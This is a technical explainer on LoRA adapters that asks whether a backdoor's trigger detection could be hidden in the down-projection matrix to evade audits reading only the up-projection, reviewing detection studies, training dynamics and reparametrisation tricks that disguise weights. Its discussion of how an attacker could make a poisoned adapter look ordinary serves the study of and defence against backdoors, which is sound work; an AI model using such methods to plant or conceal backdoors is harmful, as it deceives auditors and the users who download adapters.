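# Hiding a LoRA adapter's trigger in the down-projection matrix, and which audits still find it

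## LoRA adapters, hidden triggers and weight audits

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large neural network behaves without altering the network's own weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method as an efficient way to adapt one large language model to many tasks. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it cut the file for a single task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People share adapters on public sites, and anyone who downloads one also gets whatever its maker trained into it. That can include a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular cue appears in the input.

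For each layer it changes, a LoRA adapter has a down-projection matrix, which takes the layer's input, and an up-projection matrix, which adds to the layer's output. After ordinary training, the down-projection matrix often still looks like random noise, so an auditor in a hurry might inspect only the up-projection matrix. A malicious adapter maker could then try to hide the part that detects the trigger in the down-projection matrix.

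### What an adapter adds to a layer

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers, the vector h, by a table of weights, the matrix W₀, so each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. If the input has d_in numbers and the output has d_out, W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns. If d_in and d_out are both 4,096, the layer has 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

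LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it. The layer's output becomes

y = W₀·h + (α/r)·B·A·h

The added term is easiest to read from right to left. The matrix A, called the down-projection, has r rows and d_in columns and reduces h to r numbers. The matrix B, the up-projection, has d_out rows and r columns and expands those r numbers into a vector that the layer adds to its usual output. The number r is the rank, usually far smaller than the layer's width, and α/r is a fixed scale that the maker chooses. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 16, A and B hold 65,536 weights each. Their total of 131,072 is one 128th of what W₀ holds. An adapter normally has such a pair in many layers at once: *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a study of how to disarm backdoored adapters, worked with 168 pairs in a small Qwen model, at rank 8 and with a scale of 2. (The down-projection A has nothing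 to do with the layer that some model families call down_proj. That one is a full-sized layer of the base model, and it can carry an A and a B of its own.)

Each row of A is a direction in the input space, and each of the r numbers measures how far h points along the corresponding row. Each column of B is a direction in the output space, which the layer adds in proportion to the corresponding number. The adapter can therefore respond only to the part of h that lies in the span of A's rows, and it can change the layer's output only within the span of B's columns.

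The adapter's effect depends only on the product BA. This product, the update ΔW, has the same shape as W₀, so a user can add it (with its scale) to W₀ once and run the merged layer without extra computation. Many different pairs of B and A give the same product, so two files whose matrices look nothing alike can contain the same update. In *W2T*, a method for predicting an adapter's behavior from its weights, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) treat this as the main obstacle to reading adapters.

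Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Hu and colleagues drew A from a Gaussian distribution, but the official code and the widely used PEFT library draw it from a uniform one, as the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor.

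### Singular values and singular vectors

Weight audits rely heavily on the singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix by the directions along which it acts most strongly. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (3x₂, x₁). As the input runs through all vectors of length 1, the output traces an ellipse. The farthest points of the ellipse are at distance 3 from the centre, and the matrix sends (0, 1) to one of them, (3, 0). The nearest points are at distance 1, and the matrix sends (1, 0) to one of those, (0, 1). These distances, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values, and the list of them is called the spectrum. The input directions that produce them are the right singular vectors, and the corresponding output directions are the left singular vectors.

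A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however wide the layer is. Each is paired with one input direction and one output direction.

If the 1 in the example is replaced by 0, the matrix reacts only to the second input number and writes only to the first output number. The input (1, 0) then has no effect, while (0, 1) produces a push of size 3. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) uses this rank-one case as a simplified model of what an adapter learns. It writes the update as ΔW = γ·w·aᵀ, so that ΔW·x = γ·(a·x)·w. The vector a determines which inputs activate the update, w is the direction of its output, and γ is its strength. Real updates mix several such components in many layers. Because a single update's response is proportional to the match between a and the input, a clean on-off switch also requires the nonlinear parts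 of the model around it.

### Backdoors and the auditor's position

A backdoor's trigger is the cue that activates it, and its payload is the behaviour that follows. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of an adapter whose trigger is the rare token "cf" in the prompt and whose payload is printing "HACKED". (A token is one of the chunks of text that a language model reads.) On prompts without "cf", the adapter does what it is advertised to do.

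Ordinary testing reveals very little about a hidden trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to classify prompts as attacks or harmless requests, and added 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 clean ones. In a first run, the poisoned adapter scored 95.7 percent on the normal test set, the same as the clean adapter. When the trigger phrase was placed in front, the poisoned adapter classified every attack in the test as harmless, compared with 1.7 percent for the clean adapter.

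In the usual setting, a third party publishes an adapter for a trusted base model. Lelle's attacker controls the training data and training procedure, including the loss function, and can test the adapter as often as needed before release. The attacker cannot change the base model, whose weights anyone can verify, or interfere with the user's software. The auditor has the weights of the adapter and the base model but neither the training data nor the trigger. Assumptions about the auditor's access vary. Lelle also lets the auditor run the adapter on inputs they choose, and *Suppression Is Not Erasure* supplies twelve clean instructions to run it on. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assume the auditor has only the adapter's weights and does not know its task. Their detector, *PEFTGuard*, is trained on a large collection of clean and backdoored adapters.

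An auditor who runs an adapter can detect a backdoor only with inputs that come close to its trigger. Lelle's trigger was a citation of one internet standard, an RFC. Adapters with a fully established backdoor also fired on other RFC citations, with 96 percent success on average, but the rate was 17 percent for citations of the same form to other bodies' standards. A detector that tried various prefixes separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly when some prefixes resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters at a setting that raised no false alarms. That rate is useful, but Lelle warns that a trigger unlike any similar-looking text could evade such a set of prefixes altogether.

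Running the model is also impractical at scale, because every behavioural test requires loading a base model and generating text, and Lelle says public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of community adapters. In some cases, generating the output is itself harmful. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute want to screen image-generation adapters for the ability to produce child sexual abuse material, and generating a sample to check may be illegal.

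A check on the weights avoids these difficulties. Lelle's check takes under a second on one processor thread for an adapter with 196 pairs of matrices, and the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger. However, the auditor must first calibrate the check by learning what clean adapters for that base model look like.

### Reading the up-projection alone

An up-projection-only audit inspects only the adapter's up-projection matrix, B. A product audit inspects the update BA, which also depends on the down-projection matrix, A.

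The argument for the first kind rests on evidence that training changes A much less than B. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, found that trained copies of A resemble each other when they start from the same random values, even if the tasks differ, whereas B varies with the task. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) describes A as "almost frozen" compared with B. If A stays close to its random starting values in adapters without a hidden trigger, is it safe to inspect B alone?

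Nothing suggests that this shortcut is established practice. The published detectors mostly work on the product, BA. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute their statistics from it, and so does Lelle, who adds a ratio between the sizes of B and A. The shortcut would also save little computing time, since Lelle's check of the products already finishes in under a second. It is tempting because it lets the auditor skip a matrix that seems to have nothing in it.

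The nearest thing to an output-side audit is the method of Africa and colleagues. From each update they keep only the first left singular vector, u₁, the output direction along which the update acts most strongly, and they discard the input side on purpose. Their reasoning is that an uploader can change the trigger word or rescale the weights, but the emitted direction has to stay put if the adapter is to produce its subject. On 957 harmless adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a simple classifier reading u₁ told seven kinds of subject apart with an AUROC of 0.976. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

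Africa and colleagues also tested a hidden trigger. They trained 60 adapters to depict people of a particular apparent age, a legal stand-in for the real target, only when a rare token was present. The classifier still recovered the age group with an AUROC of 0.83, against 1.00 for adapters that had learnt age openly, but it did not recover the trigger itself. The paper compares the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which applies to three-way accuracy. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result is good but weaker than that comparison suggests. Recovery was also uneven, at 0.96 for one age group and 0.68 for another. The evasions reported in detail are added noise, rescaling and lower numerical precision, and do not include an attempt to make the output side look ordinary. The paper mentions two other techniques that were moderately effective, but withholds the details.

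Even this method depends on A as well as B, because u₁, the strongest output direction, is computed from the product BA. The vector u₁ always lies in the column space of B, the set of output directions into which the adapter can write, but A determines where in that set it falls. For example, if B is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and A is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, then u₁ is (1, 0). Swapping the two entries changes u₁ to (0, 1), even though B stays the same. B determines u₁ by itself, up to sign, only when the adapter has rank one.

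Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues read the output side of the update more literally. Their probe also starts from the product of the adapter's two matrices. In one layer of a Llama model, they translated the update's strongest singular direction into vocabulary and looked for words like "HACK" among the top 20. In adapters trained on data that was 5 percent poisoned, the first such word ranked 4.75 on average. At 1 percent the average was 20.35, where 21 means no such word appeared, so the probe found almost nothing in lightly poisoned adapters.

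Other work looks at the adapter's output while the model is running. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that an adapter adds at 40 token positions, half of them in a passage unrelated to its training, and found that they nearly always lay along a single line. This supports the idea that an adapter has one main output direction, although the published plot leaves out a task called Risk Backdoor. These vectors are measured after the down-projection matrix, A, has acted on real inputs. *LoRAScan* (2026) instead detects backdoor prompts from spikes in the output of A itself.

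There appears to be no published experiment that puts an adapter's trigger detection in A, keeps B looking ordinary, and then tests the adapter against an audit of B. The case for and against auditing only B therefore rests on algebra and on experiments on related questions. One weakness of auditing only B is that the evidence that A looks random comes from adapters trained in the ordinary way, and an attacker who controls the loss function can train differently.

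## Why the trained down-projection looks random

Two features of ordinary LoRA training tend to keep A close to its random starting values. B starts at zero, so A receives no gradient at first. On many tasks, a random A also works almost as well as a trained one, so changing it later improves little. Both features depend on settings that the adapter's maker controls.

### The gradient for A starts at zero

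Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y, and s for the fixed scale α/r. The adapter adds s·B·A·h to y, so the chain rule gives

gradient for B = s · g · (A·h)ᵀ

gradient for A = s · (Bᵀ·g) · hᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025), in *IPA*, a paper on better choices of A, start from the same two formulas. At the first step B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero whatever the data. The gradient for B is not, because A·h is a set of random numbers. The first step therefore changes only B. At the second step A has a gradient, but it is proportional to B, which is still small.

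A layer with one input and one output shows the effect. The base weight is 0, the input and desired output are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The adapter's output is b·a, where the down-projection a starts at 1 and the up-projection b starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves b to 0.1 and leaves a at 1. The second moves b to 0.19 and a to 1.009. If training continues in very small steps until the output is exact, a ends at 1.27 and b at 0.79. If the desired output is only 0.1, a ends at 1.005 and b at 0.0995.

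These end points follow because gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² at its starting value. For full matrices, the conserved quantity is AAᵀ − BᵀB, provided that A and B share a learning rate and nothing else shrinks the weights. The sum of A's squared entries then grows by the same amount as the sum of B's squared entries. An adapter that makes a small correction to the base model has a small B, so its A stays close to its starting value.

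*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, derives a related result. In the first steps of plain gradient descent, the update BA changes as the full weight matrix would in full fine-tuning, except that the change is multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀, where A₀ is the initial A. The movement of A during these steps adds a correction on the order of the learning rate cubed. *Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) likewise concludes that the initial A entirely determines the earliest optimisation.

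*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026) points out that, for a single token, every row of A's gradient is a multiple of the input h. When A does move, training therefore pushes its rows along the inputs h from the training data.

### How far Adam can move A

Most people train adapters with Adam or a similar optimiser, for which the conservation law does not hold. Adam divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large gradient, by roughly one learning rate per step. The matrix A does not move in the first step because its gradient is zero, but after that its small gradients do little to limit its movement.

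How far training moves A, relative to where it started, depends on the size of its initial entries. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that both the official LoRA code and the PEFT library draw these entries with a variance of 1/(3·d_in). For a layer of width 4,096, this gives a standard deviation of 0.009, and with a uniform distribution no entry exceeds 0.016 in magnitude. The table compares that figure with a calculation, not a measurement, of how far 1,000 Adam steps at a constant learning rate could move one entry.

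| Learning rate for A | Movement if every step has the same sign | Movement if the signs are random | Cosine similarity of A to its start, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01, or 1.1 starting deviations | 0.0003, or 0.04 deviations | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1, or 11 deviations | 0.003, or 0.35 deviations | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 1, or 111 deviations | 0.03, or 3.5 deviations | 0.27 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for two matrices that differ only in scale and near 0 for unrelated ones. Real training falls between the two cases, and a learning rate that decays over time reduces all the movements. In 1,000 steps, A can move only slightly from its initial values at the lowest rate, but at the highest it would retain little of them even if the steps had no common direction.

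The highest rate is a realistic choice. Liao and Yu trained adapters on a mathematics benchmark at nine learning rates, using the same rate for both matrices. With the standard initialization, accuracy was highest at a rate of 0.001, where it reached 62 percent, compared with 35 percent at 0.00001. Someone who tunes a single shared rate for performance may therefore choose one that lets A change substantially.

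An adapter trained with a larger learning rate for B than for A can learn quickly through B while A stays near its initial values. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) recommend this setting in *LoRA+*, arguing that equal rates prevent efficient learning in wide networks. They report accuracy gains of 1 to 2 percent and up to twice the training speed.

A can look almost unchanged entry by entry after training and still respond quite differently to particular inputs, because each row's response is a sum of thousands of products. Take an input of 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A random row with entries of about 0.009 gives a response of about 0.58, since most of the products cancel. If training shifts each entry by only 0.00014 in the direction of the matching input's sign, the shifts all add up and change the response by another 0.58. That change is as large as the row's typical random response,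 yet the row's cosine similarity to its starting value is still above 0.999. Real batches, however, contain many inputs that push in different directions, and Liao and Yu found that the alignment between A's updates and the inputs varies by module and by stage of training.

### Comparing trained matrices across seeds and tasks

The evidence most often cited for a passive A comes from Zhu and colleagues. They trained adapters on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, using tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Many different pairs of B and A give the same update, so comparing the matrices entry by entry would be misleading. They instead compared the subspaces that the matrices span, which are the row space of A and the column space of B. They chose a set of perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace, took the dot products between the two sets, summed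 their squares and divided by the rank. This canonical-correlation score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space would score about 0.008.

The experiment varied the random seed and the task:

- With one task, detecting paraphrases, and five different seeds, the trained B matrices resembled each other and the A matrices did not.
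- With four tasks and one shared starting A, the A matrices resembled each other and the B matrices did not.
- With four tasks and different seeds, neither did.

The experiment measured the likeness of trained matrices to each other, so it shows only indirectly that A stayed near its start.

Zhu and colleagues then reversed the starting values, with zeros in A and random numbers in B. By the gradient formulas, B should now be unable to move at first. The pattern of similarities did reverse, which the paper calls expected, so much of the asymmetry comes from which matrix starts at zero. Zhu and colleagues still see a difference in favour of B, because the A matrices trained from zero agreed less across seeds on the same task than the B matrices had in the standard set-up.

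The reversed start is also usable. When both matrices were trained, two standard and two reversed starts had average GLUE scores between 87.3 and 87.8. A third reversed start, in which B began with the uniform random values that LoRA's code normally uses for A, scored only 69.3. An honest maker can therefore produce a working adapter in which B, not A, keeps most of its random starting values.

Later experiments on larger models support the same conclusion about the seed. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and summarisation, with identical or different seeds for A. With different seeds, the A matrices had little in common, even when trained on the same task, while the B matrices were more alike. The paper concludes that A matrices resemble each other because they share an initialisation, not because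 they learned the same things.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MALoRA*, trained layers containing several adapters, with a router that sends each input to some of them. The A matrices within a layer were far more alike than the B matrices, whose similarity stayed below 0.05. A shared initialization could produce this pattern by itself. It is more telling that the A matrices became less alike as the training data became more varied, which Wang and colleagues interpret as A adapting slightly to the tasks.

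Yin and colleagues compared A with its starting values. They adapted the language model Flan-T5 to each of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, using a few examples per task and the same seed throughout. They trained for a fixed number of steps, enough for the training loss to reach zero. They then joined all the A matrices of each adapter into one long vector and measured its cosine similarity to the starting vector. The A vectors stayed close to their start and differed little between tasks. The B vectors formed clusters of related tasks, nearly the same clusters as in the weight changes from full fine-tuning. The paper shows these results as heat maps and gives no numbers in the text. Because the adapters shared a seed, the similarity of A between tasks follows almost automatically from A staying near its start, so the two results about A amount to one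 finding, which applies to short few-shot training.

### Why a random A often suffices

An optimiser has little reason to change A if a random one already does the job. Zhu and colleagues give an argument for this in a simplified setting, a single linear layer with squared error. Suppose the ideal change to the layer's weights is Δ, the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, and A is fixed at a random matrix Q with perpendicular rows of length 1. Their Lemma 4.1 gives the best B as

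B* = Δ·Σ·Qᵀ·(Q·Σ·Qᵀ)⁻¹

This is ordinary linear regression. The layer receives r random mixtures of the input numbers, and B* predicts the desired output change from them as well as possible. Nothing restricts the output side, so the only loss comes from input information that the mixtures do not preserve. If the inputs are redundant, that loss is small.

In the extreme case, all inputs lie in a subspace of at most r dimensions, and almost any random Q loses no information about them. For example, an adapter of rank 1 might sit on a layer with three inputs, where every training input has the form (t, t, 0). A trained A of (1, 0, 0) outputs t, while a random A of (0.5, −0.1, 0.8) outputs 0.4t. If the second adapter's B is 2.5 times as large, the two adapters behave identically on every input of this form.

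The trained and random A differ on other inputs. Given (0, 0, 1), the trained A outputs 0 and the random A outputs 0.8, which the enlarged B turns into a change of 2 in the layer's output. The lemma concerns minimising average error over the training distribution, so it implies little about rare inputs, such as most backdoor triggers. A random A can therefore be good enough for an adapter's advertised task but detect a particular phrase poorly.

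On easy tasks the measurements fit the theory. At rank 8, RoBERTa-large averaged 87.4 on GLUE with a frozen random A and 87.2 with both matrices trained. Training only A over a frozen random B gave 85.1. On harder tasks, freezing A lowered scores. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on single tasks and gave the adapters with a frozen A twice the rank, to keep the number of trained weights about equal. These adapters scored 33.1 on the mathematics test GSM8K, against 36.5 for ordinary LoRA, and 30.5 against 34.8 on the programming test HumanEval. If those gaps are real, training A helps on such tasks, and A should change more there.

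### Separating the random start from what A has learned

An exact identity separates the two sources of the adapter's output:

B·A·h = B·A₀·h + B·(A − A₀)·h

The first part of the adapter's output, which Liao and Yu call noise, is what the trained B produces from A's random starting values. The second, which they call signal, comes from the changes training made to A. They measured the energy of each part, meaning its average squared size, in Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B after three passes through 10,000 mathematics problems, repeated with three seeds.

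| Model and start of A | Noise | Signal | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, standard | 117.2% | 4.9% | −22.1% |
| Llama 3-8B, standard | 117.4% | 8.1% | −25.5% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, reduced | 3.1% | 85.9% | +11.1% |
| Llama 3-8B, reduced | 1.5% | 90.4% | +8.1% |

The shares add up to 100 percent apart from rounding. With the standard start, the noise share exceeds 100 percent because the signal and noise point in partly opposite directions and partly cancel, which makes the cross term negative. In size, which is the square root of energy, the signal was about a fifth to a quarter as large as the noise. So by this measure, most of the adapter's contribution passed through the random starting A.

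"Noise" is a slightly misleading name for the first part, because it contains the trained B. When A is frozen, this part is the adapter's entire output, and such adapters still perform well on GLUE. The split measures how much of the input side remains from initialization, not how much the adapter has learned.

Liao and Yu's proposed improvement, the reduced start, divides the initial entries of A by the square root of the layer's width, which is 64 for a width of 4,096. With this one change, the learned part of A accounted for most of the output, and the reversal appeared within the first 5 percent of a pass through the data. An A with such small starting entries would soon bear little resemblance to its start, since a few dozen steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could outweigh them. Random values dominate a trained A largely because they were so big to begin with.

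The learning rate also matters. Liao and Yu fixed A's rate at 0.00001 in most of their other experiments. If the energy measurement used the same rate, about 1,900 steps could have moved an entry by at most 0.019, compared with a typical starting size of 0.016 under their standard initialization at a width of 4,096. The finding would then describe training in which A could change only a little, and it could not be extended to a rate a hundred times higher.

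### Longer training, higher rank and reinforcement learning

Most published measurements of A's similarity come from short supervised training at modest rank. Liao and Yu ran up to ten passes through their mathematics data, but they report accuracy and training loss for those runs, not how far A moved. By the arithmetic above, A can move further with more steps unless the learning rate falls in proportion.

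Rank does not affect the variance of A's starting entries, which depends only on the layer's input width, but it can have an effect by changing which learning rate works best. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) studies how that rate should change with rank and with which matrix starts at zero. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* finds that the best rate is roughly independent of rank when the adapter uses the usual 1/r scale. Liao and Yu tried ranks from 4 to 128, again reporting performance. In their runs with standard starting values, large ratios of B's learning rate to A's were more fragile at higher ranks. That would give a careful maker a reason to choose a smaller ratio, but it does not show how far A moves.

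For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning even at small ranks, and explains this by the small amount of information that rewards supply. Little information to store might mean little change in A, but it does not show in which matrix the change ends up. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the comparison more directly. It trains adapters in four ways that lead step by step from supervised learning to reinforcement learning:

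1. training on reference answers;
2. training on the model's own correct answers;
3. also subtracting the average reward for each prompt;
4. generating fresh answers during training, with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO.

The design is meant to trace where differences in effective rank and subspace overlap come from. It covers learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005 and includes the reversed start, so it is well suited to separating the effect of the training method from that of the starting values. Direct measurements of how far A moves from its start are hard to find for reinforcement learning, for long runs, and for high ranks. Liao and Yu say their analysis is untested for reinforcement learning.

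### When A does not start as random noise

Some benign adapters start with a non-random A. Yin and colleagues collect the inputs that reach a layer when the base model processes training text, and fill A with approximations to their principal components, the directions along which those inputs vary most. Across several language models, this improved commonsense accuracy over LoRA by 1.5 points on average. When they froze A after this initialization, the method matched fully trained LoRA with roughly half the trainable weights. The EVA method also derives A from the layer's inputs. PiSSA fills both A and B from the strongest singular directions of the base model's weights, so B does not start at zero and the zero-gradient argument no longer applies.

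In such adapters, A has visible structure from the first step for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. *Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation* proposes a smaller change, rescaling the columns of A so that their size no longer varies at random. An auditor who expects every clean A to look like the PEFT library's default noise would raise false alarms on adapters made with these methods.

### What honest training does not rule out

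All these results concern people who wanted a useful adapter, used a standard initialisation and trained it in the ordinary way. The same limit applies to theory about backdoors. Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA resists backdoor attacks better than full fine-tuning does but is more vulnerable to untargeted data poisoning. Their analysis assumes that A is random, that the network is so wide that training barely changes the quantities the analysis depends on, and that the attacker can only tamper with the training data.

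By contrast, a maker who controls the whole procedure can choose the starting A, give A its own learning rate or write values into the finished file. The zero gradient affects only how an optimiser moves A from one particular start, not what A can contain. Nothing in the finished adapter file proves how its matrices were made.

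## What the up-projection shows and what it leaves out

An auditor who opens only B can work out where in a layer's output the adapter can write, but not which inputs make it write there. Most numbers the auditor might compute from B also depend on an arbitrary choice in how the file stores the update.

### The directions an adapter can write

The adapter's contribution to the output stays in the column space of B, whatever A contains. At rank 16 and a width of 4,096, that space has at most 16 of the 4,096 dimensions.

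This limit gives the auditor a test. Let w be a direction that a suspected payload would need, such as the one that makes the model more likely to print a particular word. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space of B, then

share of w that the adapter can write = ‖Uᵀ·w‖² / ‖w‖²

For a random column space of this size, the share averages 16/4,096, or 0.4 percent. An adapter with a share near 100 percent can write nearly all of w at this layer, while one with a share of zero can write none of it, whatever A contains. A lemma by Zhu and colleagues shows how the same limit affects the adapter's maker. In their linear setting, if the maker fixes B at U and trains only A, the best A is Uᵀ·Δ, where Δ is the ideal change to the layer's weights. The adapter then reproduces only the part of Δ that lies in U's column space, so an attacker who chooses U to make B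 look ordinary loses the rest.

The test needs a candidate for w, so an auditor who doesn't know the payload has to guess one. A high share shows only what the adapter could write, because a column of B has no effect on the output if the matching row of A is all zeros. A low share clears only one layer. Later layers transform what this one writes, so a direction that seems unrelated to the payload can still produce it.

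Even a correctly identified output direction may be hard to interpret. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* averaged the vectors that single-layer adapters added while the model ran, and translated the averages into vocabulary tokens. For an adapter trained to make safe choices, the top ten tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions". For adapters trained on other tasks, such as imitating a numerical function, the tokens made no apparent sense.

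### Two adapters with the same B

Suppose two rank-one adapters for a layer with three inputs and two outputs have the same up-projection, b = (1, 0), but different down-projections. The first has a = (1, 0, 0) and the second has a = (0, 0, 1). For an input (h₁, h₂, h₃), the first adapter adds (h₁, 0) to the output and the second adds (h₃, 0).

Now let the third input feature be the trigger, which is 1 when a certain phrase is present and 0 otherwise. On the ordinary input (0.7, 0.2, 0), the first adapter adds (0.7, 0) and the second adds nothing. On the triggered input (0.7, 0.2, 1), the first adds (0.7, 0) again and the second adds (1, 0). Both adapters have the same b, so no measurement of b can distinguish the adapter that ignores the trigger from the one that responds only to it.

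Rank-one adapters have also been trained on full-scale models. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained one on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 reasoning transcripts from another model. On three benchmarks, the adapter recovered 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. It has 448 pairs of vectors, and in each pair the vector a reduces the input at every token to a single number. Ward and colleagues collected the passages where each number was largest and had a language model describe what they had in common. One pair responded consistently to the token "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. These published examples are hand-picked, and the language model rated only 22 percent of the pairs as having a clear single meaning. Ward and colleagues also warn that such automatic descriptions often miss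 a component's true role. The number that marks when a pair acts comes from the vector a and the input, so the same b would act on different tokens if a were different.

Training produces B and A together, and a trained B does contain traces of the inputs. In the regression formula of Zhu and colleagues, the best B for a frozen random A depends on the covariance of the training inputs. However, each column of that B corresponds to one of the random mixtures that A makes of the input numbers, and only the matching row of A identifies the mixture. An auditor without A therefore cannot translate the traces back into input features.

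### Rewriting B and A without changing the update

For any invertible r × r matrix M,

B·A = (B·M)·(M⁻¹·A)

A maker can therefore store BM and M⁻¹A in the file instead of B and A, and the adapter behaves exactly as before. This is reparametrisation. It is easiest to follow with numbers. Let B have the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let A have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The adapter copies the first input feature to the first output and the third, the trigger, to the second output. Let M have the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), so that its inverse has the rows (1, −2) and (−1, 3). The new matrices are:

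- BM, with the columns (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0);
- M⁻¹A, with the rows (1, 0, −2) and (−1, 0, 3).

On an input that contains only the trigger, (0, 0, 1), the new down-projection gives −2 and 3. The new up-projection turns these into −2·(3, 1, 0) + 3·(2, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0), the same output as before.

The up-projection looks different. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rises from 1.41 to 3.87. Its singular values change from 1 and 1 to 3.86 and 0.26, so a matrix that acted equally in two directions now seems to have one dominant direction. The cosine similarity of its columns rises from 0 to 0.99. If the first output raises the probability of "yes" and the second raises that of "HACKED", then the second column of the original B promotes "HACKED", but both columns of BM promote "yes" more strongly than "HACKED".

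The column space is the same in both cases, namely all vectors whose third entry is 0. In general, the matrix that projects onto it is

P = B·(BᵀB)⁻¹·Bᵀ

and if BM replaces B, every M cancels, as *LoRA-Muon* (2026), a paper on optimising adapters, proves. (The formula assumes that the columns of B are independent.) Nothing else about B survives. Any two matrices with independent columns and the same column space differ only by some M, so the maker can swap one for the other and correct A to match. In particular, B can have any positive singular values whatsoever without the slightest effect on behaviour.

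*GPart* (2026), which proposes an alternative to LoRA without this ambiguity, concludes in Appendix G that any quantity that changes under such substitutions describes the representation and not the adapter. The same applies to experiments on single columns. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) considers deleting one of the r components, meaning a column of B with its row of A. Under the conditions of one of the paper's theorems, this can change the update by any amount from the smallest singular value of BA upwards, depending only on how the file stores the factors. In the example above, deleting the second component changes the update by 1 in the original version and by 7.07 in the rewritten one.

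### How the ambiguity arises in ordinary training

Benign adapters also differ in these arbitrary ways. If one maker freezes A at random values and another freezes it at the same values divided by 64, the second needs a B 64 times as large to produce the same update. Similarly, doubling the fixed scale α/r halves the B that the adapter needs. An unusual norm may therefore reflect only a configuration setting.

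Training then adds to these differences. Suppose two adapters encode the same update, but the second has A doubled and B halved. In plain gradient descent, the gradient for B is proportional to A·h, so the second adapter's next step in B is twice as large. That step is then multiplied by an A that is also twice as large, so it changes the update four times as much. By the same reasoning, the step in A changes the update a quarter as much. After one more step on the same data, the two adapters no longer behave identically. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most commonly used optimisers cause such a divergence even after this simple rescaling, and proposes one that does not. The size and layout of a trained B therefore partly reflect its training history.

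Measurements of raw matrices can still be informative when all the adapters come from the same training process, because shared settings make the matrices more comparable. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict an adapter's test accuracy from its weights, using adapters for one question-answering task. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.92 for networks that read the raw B and A, and 0.99 for their own method, which removes the ambiguity first. The gap was much wider for identifying which facial attributes an image adapter had learned, where the best network on raw matrices had an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.90 for their method. Predictions from raw matrices also became unstable when they rewrote adapters with random M matrices. An auditor of public adapters has to expect different training settings and the possibility that someone applied an M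 before uploading.

### Standard ways to remove the ambiguity

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, compare several ways to prepare adapters for a network that reads weights:

- Alignment rotates the two factors until they match a fixed template as closely as possible. This removes rotations but not the other possible choices of M.
- The singular values of the product BA are the same for every choice of M, but they omit a lot. Reversing the sign of B leaves them unchanged and can completely change what the adapter does.
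- Multiplying B and A out to the full update removes the ambiguity and loses no information, but it gives up LoRA's saving in size.
- A network with specially constrained layers, GL-net, can take in the factors directly and give the same answer for every M.

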